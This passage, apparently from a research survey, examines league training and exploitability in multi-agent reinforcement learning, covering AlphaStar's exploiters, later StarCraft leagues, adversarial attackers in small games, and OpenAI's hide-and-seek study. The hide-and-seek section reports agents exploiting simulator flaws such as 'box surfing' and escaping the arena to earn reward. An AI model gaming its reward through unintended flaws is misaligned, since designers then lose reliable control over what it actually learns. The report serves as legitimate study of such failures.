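Equal shares can also make ignoring a rare exploit the best policy. For example, an agent might have 100 past opponents, beating 99 of them 90% of the time and always losing to the other, an exploiter. A change of policy would raise its chance against the exploiter from 0 to 50% but lower its chance against each of the others from 90% to 89%. With equal shares, the agent's average win rate would fall from 89.1% to 88.6%, so training would not make the change.

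With (1 − x)², the exploiter has a priority of 1 and the other opponents have a combined priority of 0.99. The exploiter therefore gets just over half the games, and the same change raises the agent's win rate in training from 45% to 69%. Once the agent has made the change, the exploiter's share of games drops to 17%.

In a league of 900 such opponents, a single exploiter that always wins would get 10% of the PFSP games, compared with 0.1% if games were shared equally. A main exploiter would also get games from the main agents' separate 15% allocation, which doesn't shrink as more ordinary opponents join the league.

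Vinyals and colleagues describe the default weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's worst result, whereas fictitious self-play maximises its average result. But this is only the worst result against players already in the league, because no weighting can make the agent play against a strategy that none of them uses.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the system separately, using one map and only Protoss against Protoss games. They limited training to 10 billion steps, about a nineteenth of what each agent would complete in 44 days at the reported speed. On the full league's schedule, a main agent would save only five copies of itself in that time, and a main exploiter that never reached its 70% target would restart twice.

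| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding the two kinds of exploiter to the league raised the main agents' Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, by 284 points. The article gives two conflicting formulas for converting ratings into win rates. A 284-point lead means winning 67% of games under one formula and 76% under the other. The gain is large under either, and because it was measured on the main agents alone, it shows that training in a league with exploiters made them better players.

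The test opponents may have favoured the full league, though. They were 17 agents that followed chosen human strategies, plus the first 20 Protoss main agents and the first 20 Protoss league exploiters from the full training run. League exploiters made up over a third of the test, and of the three leagues, only the full one trained its main agents against league exploiters. The experiment also lacked a league with the same number of extra agents but no exploiters, so it cannot separate the benefit of exploiters from that of a larger population.

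Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. Each league chooses a mixture of its members, and the measure is the first league's win rate when both mixtures are in equilibrium. If P_ij is the chance that member i of league A beats member j of league B, and p and q are the two equilibrium mixtures, then

relative population performance = Σ p_i P_ij q_j.

A value of 50% means the leagues are even. In the following invented example, each league has two members, and the entries are A's chances of winning.

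| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In equilibrium, league A uses A1 40% of the time and A2 60%. It then wins 48% of games against either member of B, so its relative population performance is 48%. The leagues are nearly even, although each member of A is easy to exploit on its own. B2 beats A1 in 70% of games, and B1 beats A2 in 80%.

Vinyals and colleagues present relative population performance as a measure of exploitability, but it differs from the exploitability of the main agents, which played on the public ladder without their exploiters. Adding members to a league can raise its score and can never lower it if the other agents stay the same, because the league need not use the new members. Some of the rise from 6% to 62% may therefore come from the exploiters' own wins. The researchers do not specify the league they used for comparison, so the absolute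 values are hard to interpret. The Elo gain is better evidence that exploiters help the main agent, while relative population performance shows that they widen the range of strategies in the league.

### Forgetting and the choice of opponents

Another ablation left out the exploiters and changed how main agents chose their opponents. Its results include Elo and the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. A low win rate on this measure means the agent has forgotten how to beat at least one of them.

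| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| PFSP and self-play, half each | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play reached an Elo only 21 points below the mixture's, but the ratings don't show how much it forgot. On average over training, it lost more than half its games to at least one of its older versions.

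Fictitious self-play was much weaker. It has a convergence proof, but this experiment did not meet the proof's conditions. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) raised the Elo by 130 points but barely changed the lowest win rate, and adding self-play to PFSP raised the Elo by another 267 points. The agent kept what it had learned by playing old opponents and learned faster by also playing current ones.

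The lowest win rate is a kind of worst-case measure, but only over attacks that the agent's past versions played. The agent could score 71% on it and still lose every game against an attack that none of them used. The measure can show which defences the agent has forgotten, but a new attacker is needed to find the ones it never learned.

### The effect of human data

Human data made a larger difference to the ratings than exploiters did. In the same reduced setting, agents that learned without human data reached an Elo of 149, while the imitation policy alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning from that policy raised the rating to only 1,020. Then adding the penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and human build orders raised it to 1,540.

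The penalty therefore contributed 380 points, more than both kinds of exploiter together, though the experiments were separate and the gains need not add up. DeepMind explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others. An agent that follows its immediate results plays the harder strategies badly at first, so it abandons them before it has learned to use them. The penalty keeps the agent trying them.

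The ablations also varied the cap on how many actions an agent could take per minute. Elo was 1,540 at the standard cap and fell to 1,392 with no cap. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have focused on controlling units in battle at the expense of learning varied strategies.

### Were the exploiters tied to human play?

The penalty that helped the main agents could also have limited the exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues describe it as applying to agents in general. They also state that the three agent types differ only in their opponents, when they add a copy of themselves to the league and how likely they are to reset. If that list is complete, the penalty applied to the exploiters too.

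The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. AlphaStar's reference policy is a fixed imitation of people, whereas DeepNash's changes during training. One form of the divergence takes the logarithm of the agent's probability for an action divided by the imitation policy's probability, averaged over the agent's actions. It would be 0.7 if the agent always chose an action that the imitation policy takes half the time, and 6.9 if it always chose one that the imitation policy takes once in a thousand times. An exploiter could still learn the rare action if the action won enough extra games, but the exploiter would first have to try it often enough to discover that it wins.

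Strategies that people rarely or never use are therefore far from an exploiter's starting policy and hard for it to adopt. Play that looks bad is especially unlikely to appear, because the recorded games came from the top 22% of players and the final imitation stage used only wins by strong players. Resetting an exploiter always returns it to the same starting policy.

This may hardly matter against ordinary opponents, since most people play like other people, but it matters against a deliberate attack. The policies that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained against KataGo lose to human amateurs, so their success depends on play that imitating skilled humans might never lead to. AlphaStar could have had a similar weakness that its exploiters never found.

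Removing the penalty might not have produced better exploiters. An agent with no human data learned so little that it might never have found a working attack, and no ablation tested exploiters that started from human play but trained without the penalty. Even with the penalty, the exploiters quickly moved through different combinations of units over the 44 days, unlike the main agents. The professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer described AlphaStar's style as highly unusual. The penalty evidently allowed new combinations of familiar units and tactics, but the experiments do not show how far beyond human play an exploiter could go.

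### Evidence of robustness from inside the league

Vinyals and colleagues report several signs that the main agents became harder to exploit during the full training run. The main exploiters' ratings fell, while the main agents' ratings rose. Each main exploiter restarted from the same imitation policy with the same limit on training, so the falling ratings may mean that finding a weakness took more training as the run went on.

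The exploiters' falling ratings don't show that weaknesses had become rare, because the ratings came from games against the whole league. An exploiter that specialised in beating one main agent could succeed at that and still have a low rating. An exploiter may also fail because it cannot learn an attack within its training limit, as happened to the chess attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained.

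AlphaStar's ablations show that the same opponents can appear much more or less exploitable depending on how the attacker learns. The researchers trained agents against a fixed mixture of ten league exploiters, which is the same task as training an exploiter against a frozen opponent. The basic algorithm won 49% of games. One addition raised this to 73%, and another to 82%. In a separate comparison, an agent reached 82% if the network that predicted the outcome had access to the opponent's observations during training, and only 22% if it did not.

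Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against held-out opponents trained to follow 17 hand-picked human strategies, including early flying units and a "cannon rush", which attacks with defensive buildings placed near the enemy base. These opponents trained without exploiters and stayed out of the main league. The main agents beat a growing share of them as training continued, where beating an opponent meant winning more than 80 of 160 games. The figure's caption reverses this result, but the axis label and the article's text both support this reading.

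This is good evidence that the main agents learned to handle known strategies played by opponents they had not faced. It is weaker evidence that they could handle unknown strategies, because the researchers chose strategies that people already use, and none of the 17 agents trained specifically to beat the finished main agents.

The researchers also repeatedly calculated an equilibrium mixture over all players so far, which gave most of its weight to recent players. For example, one main agent entered the mixture when the league saved it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely overtaken it. This pattern is consistent with steady progress, since a league caught in a cycle would keep bringing old players back into the mixture. Like PSRO's payoff table, the calculation covers only strategies the league has already found.

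The published evaluations don't include an attacker trained against the final frozen agents with a much larger training budget. Such an attacker would have tested the agents' remaining weaknesses more directly.

### The matches against MaNa

AlphaStar's best-known defeat was an earlier version's loss to a human player. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. TLO was not playing his usual race. The agents could see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it.

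DeepMind then spent seven days training a version that controlled its own camera. It reached more than 7,000 on the company's internal version of the ladder rating, almost as high as a version without the camera. MaNa beat it live on 24 January 2019. DeepMind had not had a chance to test it against a professional before the broadcast, according to Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019).

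Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, writes that MaNa won by exploiting the agent's obvious failure to manage its units sensibly. He considers three possible explanations: the agent struggled with the camera, it needed more training, or AlphaStar had such flaws all along and MaNa needed six games to find one. Korzekwa favours the first two because the losing agent had trained for half as long as those that beat MaNa in December and seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map.

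The December results do little to rule out the remaining explanation. The two professionals faced a different agent in each of the 11 games, so they could learn only about habits that the agents shared, and neither could find a weakness in one game and try it again on the same agent in the next.

One loss by a prototype is not enough to judge how robust league training is, and the January 2019 league differed from the final one. According to DeepMind, the earlier league created new competitors from existing ones and gave each its own goal, such as beating a particular rival or using more of a certain unit. The final system replaced this with the fixed roles of main agent, main exploiter and league exploiter. The match does show that an agent can have a high internal rating and still have a weakness that an expert finds within one game. DeepMind's announcement, published on the day of the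 defeat, described league training as finding the strategies least likely to go wrong and suggested that it could help make AI systems safer.

### The public ladder

The version with exploiters used a camera view and stricter limits on its speed, and it played all three races. In its final evaluation, each main agent played 30 games on the public European ladder. The Protoss agent won 25, and the Terran and Zerg agents won 18 each, so AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games, mostly against very strong players. It reached Grandmaster level with every race.

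The researchers tried to hide which accounts were AlphaStar's. They stopped an earlier round of testing after 50 games because players had identified AlphaStar, and they spread the final games over several accounts. This is a sensible way to measure strength, since players who recognise a program may change how they play. But it gave opponents little chance to play the same agent repeatedly and keep whatever works, as an exploiter does.

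Two professional players who knew the system well still saw weaknesses. TLO, who joined the project and co-wrote the article, said that AlphaStar "doesn't always catch everything at the same time" when he attacked in several places. MaNa praised the new version in October 2019 but added that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". An attacker could follow up on these comments, but they don't measure exploitability because neither comes with a record of how often such a weakness would win a game.

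## Tests of league training after AlphaStar

Few groups had the resources to repeat AlphaStar's training run. Later researchers shrank the league, redesigned its exploiters or moved it to simpler games. Two groups also trained new attackers against agents that had finished training, a test that AlphaStar's published evaluations did not include.

### A small league loses its variety

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league in *TStarBot-X* for one race, Zerg, on one map. The league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, and it generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. The main agent kept getting stronger, but in several repeated runs it settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of unit. Han and colleagues suspected that the agents explored too little.

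Han and colleagues wanted more variety than AlphaStar's single imitation policy allowed. They fine-tuned several copies of an imitation policy, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, then started some new exploiters from these copies and others from older exploiters. To help the main agent keep up, they used hand-written rules to teach it basic facts, such as which building a unit requires. In the last 15 of the 57 days of training, they also penalized each agent for differing from its own version of about 12 hours earlier, and progress sped up.

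The changes produced a league with many more units and strategies. The final agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, two of them Grandmasters. Like AlphaStar's December 2018 version, however, they did not have to move a camera. The matches measured the agents' strength, and no opponent played more than 13 games. The added variety also came from human games, so it did little to prepare the agents for attacks that people never use.

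### Giving exploiters a target

A second Tencent group found a related problem in its own copy of AlphaStar. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent during training. The group suspected that searching the whole range of strategies had become too hard for the exploiters.

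Their system, ROA-Star, gives some exploiters a target strategy taken from a human game, with extra reward for following it. For every target, the league tracks how often the main agent wins with it and how far the main agent's actual build order departs from it. It uses these records to direct two new kinds of exploiter:

- Exploitative exploiters start from the latest main agent and receive a target with which it often wins. They keep the target until their next reset, so they can refine its execution and find weaknesses in how the main agent controls its units.
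- Explorative exploiters start from the imitation policy and receive a target that the main agent carries out badly. They look for weaknesses in its overall strategy.

Huang and colleagues changed the reward for explorative exploiters because an agent rewarded only for overall similarity to the target can earn much of the reward by building the common units and skipping the crucial ones. They rewarded each correct item only up to the first mistake, and added a training term that pushed the agent towards the item it had missed.

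They also trained agents to infer what an opponent was building out of sight, and rewarded them for scouting that improved the inference. After five days of training, this raised the main agent's win rate against one specialised opponent from 22% to 52%, and against three others by 6 to 10 percentage points.

Separate five-day runs on the same hardware isolated the effect of the exploiters. A main agent's robustness was its lowest win rate against the main agents from the other runs. Giving the exploiters random targets made the main agent more robust, and choosing their targets based on the main agent's record worked clearly better.

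Huang and colleagues then compared ten days of the full system with ten days of their AlphaStar copy. Each main agent played 100 games against every saved agent from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate against any opponent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The main agents' average win rates differ by 14 points and their lowest by 43. The AlphaStar copy's main agent won most of its games but lost almost every time to at least one opponent. However, each main agent had trained only within its own league, so the AlphaStar copy's low of 1% may reflect stronger attackers in the other league as well as a weaker defence. The other main agent's low of 44% does not include games against an attacker trained afterwards.

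ROA-Star's main agent was stronger than the AlphaStar copy's, yet its league always contained opponents that could play it about evenly. So the exploiters in the AlphaStar copy probably did worse over time at least partly because they failed to find the main agent's weaknesses. The falling ratings of the original AlphaStar's exploiters may have had the same cause. Huang and colleagues also point to AlphaStar's published ladder replays, in which Grandmasters beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush.

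After 50 days of training, ROA-Star's main agent played 20 games against each of three professionals, whom the researchers encouraged to look for weaknesses. It won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two. Huang and colleagues consider the agent robust because nobody found a strategy that kept winning. But its win rate fell as the professionals learned more about it. It led all three series early on, so it must have lost most of the later games in the two it drew. Twenty games are too few to show where the decline would have stopped.

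### New attackers in two small games

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training against many opponents protects an agent from an attacker it has never faced. The agent played against a population of opponents trained only to beat it, which differed only in the random initialisation of their networks. Training alternated between the opponents and the agent. The set-up resembles a league in which every other member is a main exploiter that never resets.

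Czempin and Gleave trained each victim for 25 million steps, then froze it and trained new adversarial policies against it for up to 50 million steps. They normally used five victims per training method and three adversarial policies per victim.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. An attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a victim trained by self-play, though some of these victims were much harder to beat than others. Training victims against larger populations, of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents, generally delayed the attack further, but each increase helped less. The attacker needed almost twice as many steps against victims trained with 80 opponents as against those trained by self-play.

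The defence required a lot of training. Each opponent trained for 25 million steps, as long as the agent itself, so using a population of 80 took 81 × 25 million steps, or about 2 billion. Even the longest attack took only 2.5% as many. Against self-play, a successful attack took up to 60% as many steps as the victim's training. The population therefore made attacks longer in absolute terms but much shorter relative to the defence. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training is often acceptable because a developer may be able to limit how many games an attacker can play against the agent.

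When the attackers trained for longer, the ranking of the two defences reversed, and self-play looked more robust at the end of the run. Attackers eventually outperformed the population-trained victims on average, whereas the average attack on self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the attackers' training became unstable. An attack that worked at 20 million steps still shows that the victim can be exploited, even if further training spoils the attack, but an average over the final attackers can hide it.

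The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player, the defender, knows which is the real target. The aggressor earns more reward the closer it is to the target and the farther away the defender is. Czempin and Gleave found no successful adversarial policy in the original game. They then let the players send each other symbols that had no effect on the game. With 50 possible symbols, an attacker playing as defender could reliably exploit an aggressor trained by self-play, although the aggressor could have ignored the messages.

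Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and using 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further gain. An attacker with as much training as the victim did no better than the victim's ordinary opponents, and one with twice as much did slightly better than they did. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. If so, the number of opponents an agent needs to train against depends more on how many distinct strategies a game has than on the size of its observations.

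### New attackers against a league in Street Fighter II

The exploitability figures in *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 dissertation, come from *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which compared league training with other methods in Street Fighter II. Both players used the character Ryu. The agents received the screen as an image and could perform each special move with a single action. All the methods started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

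The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. It trained for about 700 million steps on a single server. That is fewer than the 2 billion steps between two saved copies of an AlphaStar main agent, although steps in the two games are not equivalent.

The researchers trained a new exploiter against the highest-rated agent from each method, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives results for the left-side and right-side agents. In independent learning, two agents train against each other's current version. The two-timescale method does the same but slows one agent's learning.

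| Training method | Steps (millions) | Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

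On Li and colleagues' scale, an exploitability of 0.94 means the exploiter won 94% of its games. An unexploitable policy would score about 0.5, not 0. If a win is instead worth 1 and a loss −1, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors examples, and no games are drawn, the league agent's exploitability is 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88 out of a possible 1.

League training greatly improved ordinary play but did little to improve the worst case. On the left side, its agent rated 600 points above the one from independent learning, enough to win about 97% of games, but the exploiter still beat the two agents 94% and 96% of the time. On the right side, the league agent did slightly worse against the exploiter than the agent from independent learning, which had trained for less than a tenth as long.

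Results inside the league had looked much better. In a snapshot taken during training, the left-side main agent beat every right-side player, including the exploiters, except the current right-side main agent. It had learned to handle the attacks in its league, but the final agent still failed against a new one.

The study is limited evidence about leagues in general. The agents were not strong players, and the built-in opponent rated higher than the best right-side league agent. A much longer run might have removed more weaknesses. Win rates this close to 100% also make the methods hard to tell apart, and the averages come from only three random seeds. The researchers do not report how many steps the exploiters needed, so one agent might have resisted ten times longer than another before losing equally often, as happened on a smaller scale in Laser Tag.

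### Unfamiliar rivals in drone racing

An agent can also fail against opponents that are merely different from those in its training. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained policies to race small four-rotor drones, which can collide and disturb the air around one another. Their "league-play" has no exploiters. An agent races against its own past versions and a fixed pool of policies from two other training methods, one of which ignores opponents.

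The researchers simulated 64,000 four-drone races with opponents drawn from all the methods they compared. Policies trained by league-play finished the largest share of their races and averaged 4.96 seconds per lap. Those trained by fictitious self-play, which used only past versions of the agent as opponents, finished about 80% and averaged 5.06 seconds. Policies that had learned to fly alone were fastest at 4.93 seconds and won most often, but they crashed in most of their races.

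Four drone-racing agents that had trained together avoided one another almost perfectly by settling into compatible racing lines. When one of those policies raced against copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the course on average, because it had adapted to the particular agents it trained with. A policy trained with league-play completed about 90% in the same test, though this fell to 56% with eight drones, twice as many as in training.

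The league-play policy also transferred to real drones and a human opponent. In five one-on-one races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, it completed the full distance every time, while he completed 53% of it on average.

Varied opponents therefore helped the agents deal with unfamiliar rivals, but this is easier than resisting an exploiter. The other racers raced to finish quickly, and none had trained to make the league-play drone crash. Two of the methods in the simulated test had also supplied opponents for the league-play drone's training.

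### Current or past opponents in Big 2

Playing against older versions can waste training time when the budget is small. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared three sets of training opponents in a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. Each agent trained for 320,000 games on a laptop. It then played 1,000 games against three copies of each of three fixed programs: one moves at random, "Greedy" plays its weakest legal cards, and "Smart" follows more careful rules. An evenly matched player would win 25% of games. The table shows the results for PPO.

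| Training opponents | Win rate against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version of itself | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Past versions of itself | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The advantage of current over past versions is only 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. With 1,000 games per result, that is at most about one and a half standard errors. Each setting was trained only once, so this doesn't account for differences between training runs. A second learning algorithm showed larger gaps in the same direction. Patwa suggests that past versions make mistakes the agent can already punish, but that their variety might improve robustness in longer training.

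In AlphaStar's ablation, self-play also got a higher rating than fictitious self-play, but it led to more forgetting. The Big 2 experiment tested only the benefit of training against current opponents, because none of the three programs could adapt to the agent's weaknesses.

The agent trained only against Smart also did worse against Smart than the self-play agent did. An exploiter is likewise trained to beat one particular opponent, so using the Smart-only agent to measure how exploitable Smart was would have given an underestimate. Patwa attributes the result to Smart repeatedly leading the game into the same kinds of situation, which left the learner with too little experience of others. An exploiter that first trains against varied opponents might therefore be a stronger test than one that trains only against its target.

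### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested agents against different kinds of opponents.

| Study | Source of variety in training | Opponents in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Different sets of human games | Four expert players |
| Huang and colleagues | Human strategies chosen by the main agent's record | Saved agents from two leagues; professionals |
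| Czempin and Gleave | Random initialisation of 2 to 80 opponents | New attackers, up to 50 million steps |
| Li and colleagues | AlphaStar's roles, with four learners per side | New attackers, trained until they stopped improving |
| Geles and colleagues | Past versions and other training methods | Policies from the compared methods; a champion |
| Patwa | Current or past versions | Three fixed programs |

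Both groups that trained new attackers against the agents found ways to beat them, except for some of those in Laser Tag. The more encouraging results came from opponents that had not trained against the finished agent and from professionals, who had 20 games to adapt to it.

Population size alone does not explain the differences. Two opponents were almost enough in Simple Push, while 80 only delayed the attack in Laser Tag. The source of variety seems to matter at least as much, since Huang and colleagues made their agent more robust on the same hardware by changing what their exploiters looked for. Their agent was the strongest StarCraft player among these systems to face opponents who deliberately looked for weaknesses, but they did not train a new exploiter against it.

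None of the six studies added the successful new attackers to training, retrained the agent and attacked it again. Researchers have done this in Go, where the agents are superhuman and the attacks are far better documented.

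## Strategies that emerged in hide-and-seek and other competitive games

Competing agents sometimes develop strategies that nobody programmed or directly rewarded. Researchers can record when each strategy appears during training and which opposing strategy made it worthwhile. The best-known example is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019).

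### The hide-and-seek game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world. The arena contains randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine boxes, and two ramps. Agents can move, grab an object in front of them, and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees what is in front of it unless something blocks the view.

Each game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. The first 96 steps are a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward. After that, the hiders receive +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents lose 10 points for going too far outside the arena, and they earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

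All the agents used the same policy network, which learned by self-play with PPO, without exploiters or a population. When each agent had its own network, the same strategies appeared but took more games to develop.

### Six stages of strategy

| New strategy | What made it worthwhile | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | The reward for seeing or staying hidden | From the start |
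| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | Seekers catch hiders in the open | 25 million |
| Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and jump in | They can no longer see or reach the hiders | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | Ramps make shelters useless | 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of a box to the shelter ("box surfing") | They can no longer move the ramps | 380 million |
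| Hiders lock every box before building the shelter | Any loose box can carry a seeker | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million episodes. The counts are approximate. In a separate measurement by Baker and colleagues, agents started locking the ramps after 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of training.

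The sequence is clear evidence of an autocurriculum, because the rules and the reward stayed the same while each new strategy was a response to something the other team had learned.

Hide-and-seek also shows how long a blind spot can last. After the hiders began locking the ramps, the seekers took about 270 million episodes to find a way around this defence. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the final stage. The defence looked reliable throughout that period, even though the attack that would defeat it was already possible.

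The hiders then needed only about 70 to 80 million episodes to respond to box surfing. They had also countered the seekers' use of ramps much faster than the seekers had discovered it. The hiders probably responded faster to box surfing because they already knew how to lock objects, while the seekers got no reward from box surfing until they completed the whole sequence.

The hiders' reward continued to fall even after they learned to lock the boxes to prevent box surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

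The number of stages depended on the training setup. Removing the walls reduced it from six to four, or to two when each team had only one agent. In some of those runs, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields. Agents that learned from smaller batches of experience (8,000 or 16,000 samples per update instead of 64,000) never reached the ramp defence. Agents can therefore stop finding new strategies even when the game allows more.

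Baker and colleagues think the game in its current form probably has no seventh stage. They may be right, but they had also expected the fourth stage to be the last. They don't report training new seekers against the final hiders after those hiders had stopped learning.

### Why box surfing matters

Box surfing depends on an unintended feature of the simulator, which lets an agent move by applying a force to its own body even when it is not touching the ground. Grabbing an object binds the agent to it, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can push itself along and take the box with it. A person standing on a crate could not do this, because pulling the crate forwards would also push their feet backwards against it.

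The boxes were too high to climb directly, so a seeker had to drag an unlocked box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab it and ride to the shelter. OpenAI says in its summary that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

The reward depended only on whether a seeker could see a hider, so agents could earn it by relying on a flaw in the simulator as well as by using a strategy the designers had planned. Agents also exploited other flaws, including one that let some hiders escape from the arena while shielding themselves with boxes.

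Competition also produced surprising strategies that did not depend on a flaw. In one variant of the game, the seekers scored by collecting food, and the hiders had to protect it. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

An exploiter in a league also learns whatever wins, so it can find attacks that its designers would never think to test. But it may spend its training on flaws in the simulator, and beating an agent that way might reveal little about how the agent would perform elsewhere.

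### Measuring what the agents learned

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work trains agents for one niche or prepares them for situations they have never experienced. Baker and colleagues tested this with five new tasks. They trained agents from the hide-and-seek game further on each task and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first trained to explore.

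| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls, then predict how many went left or right | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
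| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is surprising because the agents had already built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were too entangled to reuse easily, and that the better results came from reusing how it represented the world.

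Progress in the game was also a poor predictor of these results. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. First-stage agents were much better at counting objects, an ability that later training removed. Only memory and navigation improved steadily. In the lock-and-return task, agents from the sixth stage performed 20% better than those from the first.

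The agents coped with modest changes to hide-and-seek itself. When the researchers added more hiders, ramps or boxes than the agents had seen before, the hiders' reward fell only gradually, even without further training. But an attacker can search for situations that are much more unusual than these.

### Competition compared with curiosity

The exploring agents learned through intrinsic motivation, which means that an agent earns reward for exploring instead of for winning. In the simplest version, the program counts how often the agent has visited each state of the world and pays

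reward = 0.1 / √N,

where N is the number of visits. A state pays 0.1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth.

When a state consisted only of the positions of the boxes, the agents moved around and pushed boxes often. When it included everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, they moved less and handled the boxes much less, because with so many details, almost any small movement produces a new state. A more advanced method, which rewards an agent for observations that a second network predicts badly, did only slightly better.

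Baker and colleagues conclude that competition may scale better to complex worlds because nobody has to specify which details are interesting. Their evidence is suggestive, although movement is a crude measure of meaningful behaviour. The result also matters for exploiters rewarded for unusual play, which may learn little of use if the reward counts every detail as new.

### Simulated wrestlers

Two years earlier, Bansal and colleagues had used competition to teach simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to move. These agents wrestled in a ring, raced past each other to opposite goals, tried to block a runner, or took and defended penalty kicks. The winner generally received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000.

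An untrained humanoid cannot stand, so it would almost never win by chance. For roughly the first 10–15% of training, the agents therefore also received rewards for basics such as standing and moving forwards. These rewards gradually faded to zero. The agents later learned moves that they were not specifically rewarded for. Blockers raised a hand to stop runners, and runners learned to duck. Wrestlers charged head first, and one opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.

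Agents that kept the early rewards throughout training played worse. These wrestlers mostly stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. This comparison is good evidence that the more complex moves came from competition.

The choice of opponents also mattered. For each body type, Bansal and colleagues trained four wrestlers, each against a different selection of its own past versions, then matched the four against one another. The table gives average win rates. Some games ended in draws.

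| Training opponents | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Newest fifth of all versions | 40% | 36% |
| Newest half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both the ant and the humanoid. The best alternative differed between them, perhaps because an early humanoid falls over without being pushed, so its opponent learns nothing, while an early ant can still be a useful opponent in a small ring. These rankings are tentative because there was only one agent per setting. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) later reported better results in a similar contest between ants when opponents came from a population of four or eight agents instead of from random past versions.

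Bansal and colleagues also noticed overfitting. After long training against one opponent, an agent could beat that opponent but do badly against others that had started from a different random seed. To reduce this, they trained three policies together and drew each policy's opponents from the whole group. This clearly helped the humanoids but made little difference to the ants, whose behaviour varied less between runs.

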